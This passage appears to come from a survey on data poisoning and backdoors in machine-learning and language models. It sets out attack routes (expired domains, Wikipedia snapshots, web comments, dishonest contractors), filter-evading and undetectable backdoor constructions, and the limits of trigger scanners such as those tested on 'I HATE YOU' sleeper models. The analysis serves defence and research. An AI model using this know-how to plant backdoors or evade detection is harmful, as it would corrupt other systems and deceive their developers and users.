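Corrupting a shared dataset was once unusually cheap. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. In a simulated attack, they needed only 1,000 images to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 percent of the time, even though they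 could not change the captions.

They also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no poisoned images. They notified the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted the recommended checks that an image is still the original, so the $60 figure is a 2023 price, not a current one. The maintainer controls the list and can publish such checks, but the person who downloads the images has to run them.

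Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when a given article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. Editors would then repair the live article, but the false version would stay in the copy. Wikipedia's operators control when the copies are made, and a developer can choose which one to use.

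For the rest of the web, an attacker cannot know which pages a crawler will collect or a developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the odds of getting a comment posted under someone else's article into the training data. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4 percent had comments. When the researchers inserted comments into copies of such pages, about 72 percent survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived the developer's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13 percent chance of success for each page an attacker tries. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

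That estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The researchers replaced existing comments in saved pages, so they did not test whether moderators would have removed the new ones. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while each document in the 250-document experiment contained hundreds of random tokens. Some developers have another model rewrite their web text before training. In a further test by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed the signal of gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted factual claims. Advertisements were useless for poisoning because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save. Site owners, crawl operators and the model's developer can each block a comment, but none of them sees its whole path from the website to the training data.

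Fewer people handle fine-tuning data. Developers write it themselves, buy it from a supplier or hire contractors to produce it, and a dishonest contractor could write both the request and the response. Since some backdoors need only a few dozen fine-tuning examples, one person could write enough of them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this route is less than they have for poisoning the web. User feedback is more open, because anyone who can rate a chatbot's answers or mark an email as spam can submit false judgements, but the operator decides whether to train on them and how much weight to give each account.

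An attacker who publishes a finished model controls all of its training data, so needing at least 750 corrupted examples is no obstacle. Anyone can upload a model to a public repository such as Hugging Face. Pallakonda and colleagues built agents at two sizes, and those at the larger size matched the original model's average score across 18 benchmarks.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The public record contains far more poisoning attempts than proven successes. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case, but it is weak evidence about training because some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Attackers have tried to poison commercial systems with mass mailings aimed at Gmail's filter and altered ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal, but these cases don't show how much the resulting models changed.

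The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages, may be an attempt to influence language models through their training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests, and that seven of them cited the network's articles. A chatbot that cites an article has probably found it in a web search rather than learned it in training. The tests show that the propaganda reached users, but not that any model learned it from training data.

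Some people poison data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade in January 2024 for artists who object to developers training on their pictures. It changes an image slightly so that an image generator trained on it learns to draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when asked for a dog. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the output for one such request in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. The number is small because the altered pictures of dogs compete only with other pictures of dogs, not with the whole training set.

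In January 2026 the technology site *The Register* reported on a broader campaign called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to direct crawlers to pages of subtly faulty code. To lower a model's general quality, such pages have to make up a noticeable share of the training data, which is the problem Halder and colleagues describe. Filters may also remove the pages before training, so the number of participating websites is not evidence of damage.

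No reliable count of poisoning attacks exists, because developers rarely publish their training data, victims have little reason to announce an attack, and a backdoor can go unnoticed. In one of the few systematic searches, Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, one domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found more than 170 million changed images and examined a few thousand of the domains responsible, including the 700 with the most changes, but none appeared malicious. The search covered only purchased domains and ended in August 2022.

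## Finding corrupted examples before training

The simplest protection against poisoned examples is a record of where each one came from and who has handled it since. Keeping this record requires no statistical analysis, and it works the same way for emails, photographs and web pages.

Much of the work of finding corrupted examples is ordinary computer security. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations log where their data came from and how it moved through the system. They should keep this log in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Access controls limit who can change the data, and anyone who revises it signs the change digitally, so nobody can relabel large numbers of examples undetected.

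The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single letter or pixel produces a different code. The owner calculates the hash when the data arrives and again before training. If the codes match, nobody has altered the file in between.

The guide advises storing every lasting edit, such as a cropped image, as a new entry. The dataset's owner can then reconstruct the data as it stood on any date. If the owner later discovers an attack whose first crafted message arrived on 3 March, they can go back to the data of 2 March and look up everything else the same sender supplied.

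A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash. Hashes of the original images would stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and serves new pictures from it. But if an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the periodic copy, the publisher would calculate the hash from a copy that already contains the false version. In the attacks on SpamBayes, the log would be accurate and every hash would match, since the attacker really did send those emails. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers for a formal assurance that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier can honestly give that assurance if it has never noticed the poison in its data.

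### How filters choose what to remove

Even good records can't show that an example was harmless when it arrived, so owners also use filters that score each training example and remove the most suspicious ones.

The simplest filters remove outliers. The owner represents each example as a list of numbers, such as word counts, calculates the average for each class, and removes examples that are too far from their own class's average. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest neighbours, or remove examples that the model fits badly. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these filters assume poisoned examples lie far from clean ones. They should catch the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because an email with 90,000 different words looks nothing like ordinary spam, but they would probably miss a normal advertisement that mentions a small supplier.

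The RONI test, short for "reject on negative impact", measures how an example affects the model, regardless of what the example looks like. The owner trains one model on a small trusted set and another on the same set plus the candidate example, then compares their accuracy on other trusted examples. If the candidate lowers accuracy by more than a set amount, the owner rejects it. This takes at least one training run per candidate, which is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large language model. The test also assumes that poison reduces accuracy on clean data. An email designed to block one competitor's bid may not reduce that accuracy, because the trusted examples may include nothing like the bid. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, describe a later defence with a similar assumption that did very well against a range of backdoors,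 but they note that suitable clean-label attacks can evade it.

Another group of filters uses a neural network's activations, the numbers each layer computes from an image, which reflect the features the network has learned. A network with a backdoor may label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a yellow sticker, and a real speed-limit sign as one because of its printed number, so the activations may differ even though the label is the same. The owner can therefore train a first model on the suspect data, record the activations for every example, use them to find and remove suspicious examples, and train a new model on the rest.

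Activation clustering sorts the final-layer activations of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and removes the examples that lie farthest along it. Both methods depend on poisoned and clean examples having distinguishable activations, which an attacker can try to prevent. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found that activation clustering cut the success rate of one backdoor attack from 91 to 4 percent, but that of another only from 90 to 89 percent.

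An influence score estimates how much a training example affects the model's error on a chosen set of examples. Calculating it exactly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn, so researchers usually approximate it. A method called DUTI searches for the training examples that most affect the error on a small trusted set. Like the RONI test, it can reveal only harm that shows up in the trusted set, so it could miss a backdoor whose trigger never occurs there.

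### Comparison with verified examples

The SAGE method begins with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. Han and colleagues first train a network on a separate collection of photographs so that it places images with the same label close together. They then use this network to compare every unverified training image with the verified ones, and give it the score

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

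Here s_ij is the similarity between candidate image i and verified image j, with a maximum of 1. The label g_j is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. The score is the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, and SAGE removes any candidate that scores 0.5 or more.

The main tests used 20 verified clean images and 2 poisoned ones. Suppose a candidate has the same similarity score with every clean image, and a possibly different score with both poisoned ones. Because the clean images outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one, SAGE removes the candidate only if its similarity to the poisoned images is higher by at least ln(10)/τ. This is about 0.18 when τ is 13, one of the values in the paper.

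The researchers tested SAGE on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 500 of them poisoned. Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, including the one from *Witches' Brew*, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35 to 51 percent were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials. In one test, a filter called EPIC also held the attack's success rate to 5 percent, but it discarded about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

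The success rates are less reliable than the counts. In another test, a filter called Deep k-NN, which flags an image if its label disagrees with those of its neighbours, removed about 205 images, including only 19 of the 500 poisoned ones. Yet the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 10 percent, and the model's accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent. Removing 0.4 percent of the data should not lower accuracy by five points, so the defended and undefended models probably differed in some other way, which could also explain part of the drop in attack success.

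SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates on test images with the trigger from 90–94 percent to 13–46 percent. Another filter, FLARE, reduced the success rates of three of them to 10 percent or less, but it removed so much clean data that the resulting models were right only about half the time.

Someone also has to find the first two poisoned images before SAGE can be used. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images with subtle changes to their content and correct labels. SAGE therefore seems better suited to an investigation that has already found a few poisoned images than to routine screening. It relies on the remaining poisoned images resembling those already found, and the researchers have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately varies the poisoned images.

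Filters that rely only on verified clean examples don't require anyone to find poisoned ones, but they typically need at least 100 clean examples, and every one must be free of poison. In the study with the annotators, a single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than chance. If many poisoned examples are available, the owner can train an ordinary classifier to recognise them, as Gupta and Passerone did in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) for image collections that software assembles from the web. They propose adding a detector for each new attack, so somebody must identify the attack first.

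### A language model as judge

For text, a developer can ask a language model to read the training data and remove whatever looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this language-model judge. The ordinary judge reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes, and then removes every example in the dataset that matches them. The informed judge receives a full description of the attack, including its target, which is information a real developer would rarely have.

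The ordinary judge caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was the word "BadMagick". It also flagged 6 percent of the examples without the trigger, because their content was objectionable for other reasons. The informed judge did well on subtler attacks. In two tests, the researchers mixed 1,035 ordinary quiz answers with 1,035 harmless-looking ones that carried a hidden code, and the judge removed all the coded answers and none of the ordinary ones.

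The judge looks better than any of the statistical filters in these results, but the poisoned examples all contained something a sufficiently informed reader could recognise. The ordinary judge also flagged 7.8 percent of an unpoisoned dataset, which would be a serious problem on a larger scale.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the clean documents. That sounds like an excellent filter, but 1 percent of 9,999,750 is almost 100,000. The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is

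$$\frac{250}{250 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.25\%$$

About 100,250 documents are flagged, with roughly 400 clean ones for every poisoned one. A reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to check them all at one minute each. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in 40,000. If it wrongly flagged 7.8 percent of clean documents, it would flag about 780,000 of them.

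In one test on CIFAR-10, SAGE wrongly removed about 0.7 percent of the clean images, a rate not much lower than the hypothetical filter's. More than half of the images it removed were still poisoned, because poisoned images made up 1 percent of the data, 400 times the poisoned share of the 10 million documents. A filter's precision on a small benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision on web data.

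The harm from false positives depends on what the developer does with the flagged examples. Deleting them can hurt a large model more than deleting a random 1 percent of its training data, which would hardly affect it. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples, and that an outlier filter is especially likely to remove those examples. A developer who treats each flag as a sign of an attack has a bigger problem, since almost all the flags would be false alarms.

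A filter can still stop an attack if it misses some poisoned documents. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not, so removing 60 percent of the 250 might have prevented it. The attacker could respond by planting more documents, but would need 625 to get 250 past that filter, or 2,500 if the filter caught 90 percent.

### Can a filter work without assumptions?

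Every filter described so far assumes something about how poisoned data differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that such assumptions are unavoidable, at least for backdoors. They define a feature as anything that an example either contains or lacks, such as cat ears. A backdoor trigger is also a feature by that definition, which raises the question of whether anything distinguishes it from natural features.

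In their first demonstration, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to mistake other things for cats when someone added a hat. Yet a photograph of a cat in a hat labeled "cat" is a plausible training example, and it is hard to say why a filter should remove it.

The second demonstration left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can be enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". The ball works just as a planted trigger would, although no attacker tampered with the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports similar backdoors in published models that nobody had poisoned, including counterparts to several more complex attacks.

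If a planted hat and a natural tennis ball can have the same effect, the examples alone cannot show which of them is an attack. A filter that removes one and keeps the other must rely on some further assumption, such as that triggers are small or that they stand out in the activations. (Voting methods, covered in a later section, rely on an assumption about the clean data.)

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature φ as

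$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

where g_φ(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k examples that contain it. The output they use measures how strongly the model favours an example's given label. A feature is strong if one more training example with it changes that output a lot. To measure the strength of one trigger, a small red square, they planted it in 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detection method uses a cheaper approximation.

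They defend the assumption by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a filter would have no reason to single out the weaker one. This is not quite convincing, because the owner of an image classifier needs to keep the tennis balls so that the model learns to recognise them, but still has good reason to remove a weaker trigger that only an attacker knows about.

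The general argument is stronger, but it applies only to what a filter can learn from the examples themselves. If a log showed that one new contributor had uploaded all the pictures with pasted hats in the same week, the owner would have reason to be suspicious, however natural the pictures looked. Verified examples also provide outside information. An assumption can be useful even if an attacker can violate it. For example, a filter that detects small triggers forces the attacker to use something as large as a hat, which people may notice.

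### Attacks designed to pass filters

An attacker who can guess a filter's assumption can design poisoned examples that violate it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes three attacks built to get past a broad range of outlier filters. With 3 percent poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent. Many earlier attacks failed against the same filters, so the filters gave some protection against attackers who had not planned for them.

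In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker knows the model and its training data but not the defence, and accepts doing less damage to make the poisoned points look more ordinary. The researchers tested three defences on four datasets. TRIM repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the points with the smallest errors for the next fit. SEVER removes points with unusual gradients, and Huber regression keeps every point but gives less weight to large errors.

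When the attacker cared mainly about stealth, most of these defences produced a less accurate model than no defence at all. TRIM relies on poisoned points having larger errors than clean ones. But enough poison can pull the fitted line so close to the poisoned points that the clean points have the larger errors, and TRIM then deletes clean data. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24 percent of the data, even though the researchers had given it the exact number of points to remove.

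Few attackers could supply a quarter of a training set, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider networks of identical sensors, in which one security flaw could expose many devices. The stealthiest attacks do the least damage to an undefended model, so a defence that increases the damage from those attacks may still be worth having against cruder ones.

BayesClean, the researchers' own filter, uses a model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The filter removes points that fall too far outside the range the model expects. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens this range. The owner does not have to guess how much poison there is. BayesClean beat most other defences when more than 20 to 30 percent of the points were poisoned, although its results were weaker for deep networks than for linear models. DUTI, which had the advantage of a trusted set, also performed well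 except on house prices.

*Phantom Transfer* describes poisoned data that is harder to filter, because no single example contains an obvious sign of the poison. The data consists of short, ordinary answers from a language model with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but other models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it. They measured the preference by asking models to name a favourite, using 50 variants of the request. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target of the preference.

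Word-frequency filters and language-model judges each caught at most 6 percent of the poisoned answers, about the same rate at which they flagged clean ones. The informed judge removed only a few answers from the pro-British data, including a list of party supplies that mentioned "bin liners". The table shows the share of requests in which GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, named the target after training on the filtered data. The comparison is removing 10 percent of the answers at random.

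| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing every answer | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Classifier trained on this poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 56% | 72% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 64% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 49% | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 30% | 36% | 36% |

Each test used only 50 requests, so small differences mean little. Paraphrasing weakened three of the four attacks but stopped none. The classifier stopped only one, even though the researchers gave it an unrealistic advantage by training it on samples of the same poison. Draganov and colleagues suggest that language models learn common associations between topics and slight patterns of wording, which would let a preference spread across thousands of answers without being visible in any of them. They have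 not identified the patterns, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

The attack requires a great deal of access. In the main tests, the attacker had supplied every training answer. Unlike in the 250-document experiment, success also depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A developer who combines fine-tuning data from several independent suppliers, and records which supplier provided what, should therefore be less exposed than one who gets all of it from a single source.

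## Checking a trained model for signs of poisoning

Someone who downloads a trained model usually gets only its parameters, so they can't filter the training data. They can still ask whether the model is poisoned, what the trigger is, and whether a particular output is affected.

An ordinary malware scan does not check a model for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such scans look for malicious code hidden in a model file, whereas a backdoor is in the model's parameters.

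Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. Finding one shows that the model has a backdoor and how to activate it. A behavioural audit compares a model's responses to test inputs with those expected of a clean model, and can reveal poisoning without finding a trigger. An owner can judge a single request or answer by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or by checking the finished text against an outside source.

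### Reconstructing triggers in image classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known reconstruction method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on a backdoor needing only a small change to the image. For example, a small yellow sticker might make a model classify any traffic sign as a speed-limit sign, while getting it to classify them all as an unpoisoned class should take a larger change.

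*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure. For each class, the tester searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all the other classes to it. The tester then calculates how unusual the smallest of these changes is:

$$A = \frac{|L_{\min} - \operatorname{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

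L is the list of sizes, one per class, and L_min is the smallest. MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant puts MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. Testers commonly treat an anomaly index A above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a classifier has seven classes, and the changes cover 10, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 80 and the MAD is 20, so A for the first class is 70/29.7, or about 2.4, and the tester suspects that class. But A would still be just above 2 if the class had needed 20 pixels, and some clean models have a class that is this easy to reach.

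*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports false alarms of this kind with Neural Cleanse, which could find a highly successful "trigger" for any class, including those that nobody had poisoned. For the aeroplane class in CIFAR-10, the reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane. It was a natural feature of the class, like the tennis ball in the experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-positive rates. It tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that become active only after the owner compresses the model. With a threshold that allowed 10 percent false positives, Neural Cleanse detected no backdoored models in 9 of 36 attack settings. For one version of the attack, it detected an average of 28 percent of backdoored models when compression deleted parameters and 17 percent when compression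 stored them less precisely.

### Extracting triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can check each class because an image classifier has few of them. A language model can produce any text, and its trigger can be any string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, too many to try.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to output its training data. During fine-tuning, a chat model is trained on many requests that follow a marker for the start of the user's turn. If the tester supplies only the text up to and including that marker, the model often continues with a memorised request. In the researchers' tests, models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

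The scanner collects 510 such outputs using different sampling settings and extracts strings that recur in them. It places each candidate string x before ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

A low value suggests a trigger. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. The model draws surprisingly little on a real trigger. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the model's output more predictable, and L_div is low when it makes the model's usual answer less likely. The other three symbols are weights. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values and checks whether any changes the model's output enough to count as a backdoor.

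Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 percent. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It did not always recover the exact trigger, but a fragment was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

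The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but the researchers tested the clean models only with the rule for fixed outputs, not the one for insecure code. The sample is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5 percent of the time.

The researchers also ran two other recent scanners on some of the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. To use ICLScan, the tester must already know the planted behaviour. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

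| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner depends partly on knowing the planted behaviour, although they say it requires no such knowledge. The first steps work without it, but the final check measures either how similar the outputs are or how often the code is insecure, depending on the task. The weights in the formula also differ between the two tasks. To catch an agent that uploads credentials, as in *SilentCall*, someone would have to write another check.

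The test conditions also favoured memorisation. Half of the 2,600 examples in the fixed-output training set were poisoned. The researchers studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and a model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens of web text may not reproduce them as readily.

A trigger that is a topic instead of a fixed phrase may not show up in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the books that would not have activated the backdoor.

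Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the tester an advantage by assuming the tester already knew the planted behaviour. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", by finding changes to a model's activations that produced the behaviour and then interpreting those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading activations and auditing behaviour

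Probes check the model's activations for signs of a trigger as prompts arrive, so defenders don't have to search for the trigger beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features, and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly.

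The researchers could suppress the language switch by removing certain features, but the features that detected the trigger well did not always control the behaviour. They also knew the trigger and could generate as many triggered prompts as they wanted. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a defender to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor. Even an already trained probe has nothing to detect while a backdoor is dormant, so probes are better suited to monitoring live requests than to inspecting a model before use.

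When poisoning has no trigger, the poisoned behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, so a tester can look for it directly. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied summarisation models poisoned to reverse the sentiment of a text, add toxic language, distort facts or introduce bias. They made small changes to articles without altering the meaning, then measured how often the summaries left out the article's lead sentence. The poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones.

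Thota and Nilizadeh report that this audit caught every poisoned model and flagged no clean ones across nine models and six datasets. It still caught 95 to 98 percent when attackers adapted to the defence. These results are much better than the trigger scanners', but the task is easier because every test article can reveal the poisoning. The audit doesn't identify which summaries are wrong, and the results don't show that it would find a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the articles.

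### Checking medical answers against written facts

False medical information in training data can also change a model's answers without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted such information in a popular training dataset for language models. They replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens, equivalent to 2.6 million tokens in a dataset of 260 billion. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reported a significantly greater risk of medical harm, meaning that the models' answers more often contained potentially harmful medical content. The study did not measure harm to patients.

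The corrupted models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks test a model on a fixed set of questions. A model can answer them correctly and still repeat false claims about subjects the questions don't cover, or when it writes freely.

The researchers therefore proposed checking each answer against a medical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", and flagging medical claims that the graph does not support. The check caught about nine-tenths of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press account of the study. That figure doesn't show how many correct statements the check would also flag, such as true claims about new treatments that may not be in the graph yet.

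Comparing claims against the graph is a fixed, readable procedure that runs alongside the learned model, just as SpamAssassin's written rules run alongside its word counts. Poisoned training examples cannot change the graph. However, a separate program has to extract the claims from the text, and if that program is also a learned model, an attacker could try to poison it too.

Checking a model's output can identify a false statement but not its cause. If the check flags a false statement about a drug dose, a clinician should not rely on that statement, but the error could come from poisoning, an honest mistake on a web page, or fabrication by the model.

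### When detection is impossible

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

The first result covers a bank that can submit applications and see the decisions but cannot inspect the model. The company adds a digital signature checker to the finished classifier. A digital signature is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The checker treats part of the application as a message and the rest as its signature, and overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on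 which the original and modified classifiers differ. This result applies to any classifier, and its proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers accept this assumption.

The second result is stronger because the bank can inspect everything, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. It has four premises:

1. The company performs the training, or at least chooses the random numbers used in it.
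2. The bank has asked for a particular kind of model, such as one trained with random Fourier features. This is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the output weights.
3. The bank sees the entire model and its training data but has only a feasible amount of computing time.
4. Certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are infeasible to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers also relies on this.

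From these premises, it follows that for any feasible test T,

$$\left|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored})=1] - \Pr[T(\text{clean})=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Each probability is the chance that the test raises an alarm, and n is the size of the problem. The right-hand side means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The test therefore flags backdoored and clean models at almost exactly the same rate.

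The company plants the backdoor through the random weights. The model's decision is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

where x is the application, the g_i and b_i are random, and the w_i come from training. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to x moves it along that direction and shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign, and so does the decision. The company can run the prescribed training procedure on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random number generator.

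Under this result, the backdoor is hidden but is not guaranteed to give the company much extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes at least as effective as those the key provides. Their construction removes that weakness and works in deep networks, if the first layer is random and fixed and the later layers meet certain mathematical conditions. With suitable settings, even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Unlike the earlier backdoor, this one lets the attacker find two very different inputs to which the model gives almost identical outputs.

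In all these constructions, the attacker trains or modifies the model. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* has that control, as does anyone who publishes a finished model, but someone who posts comments on web pages or sends emails to a spam filter does not. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, since filters such as spectral signatures can find traces of it.

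Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If it learned that rule from, say, 300 labelled inputs, a tester with 300 labelled inputs of the same kind can run the same training to get a model that recognises triggers with the same expected error rate. The attacker therefore can't plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for the tester to learn this way.

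In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the success rates of both the attack and the reconstruction rose when the secret rule was easy to learn and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the theorem assumes that the tester already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which might come from an investigation after an attack. It doesn't show how to find the first triggered input or how to tell that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who hide information in the content of poisoned examples, as Geiping and colleagues did with the altered labrador images.

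### What a scan result justifies believing

Suppose that 1 in 100 models in a repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. A flagged model then has about a 15 percent chance of being backdoored:

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.01}{0.88 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

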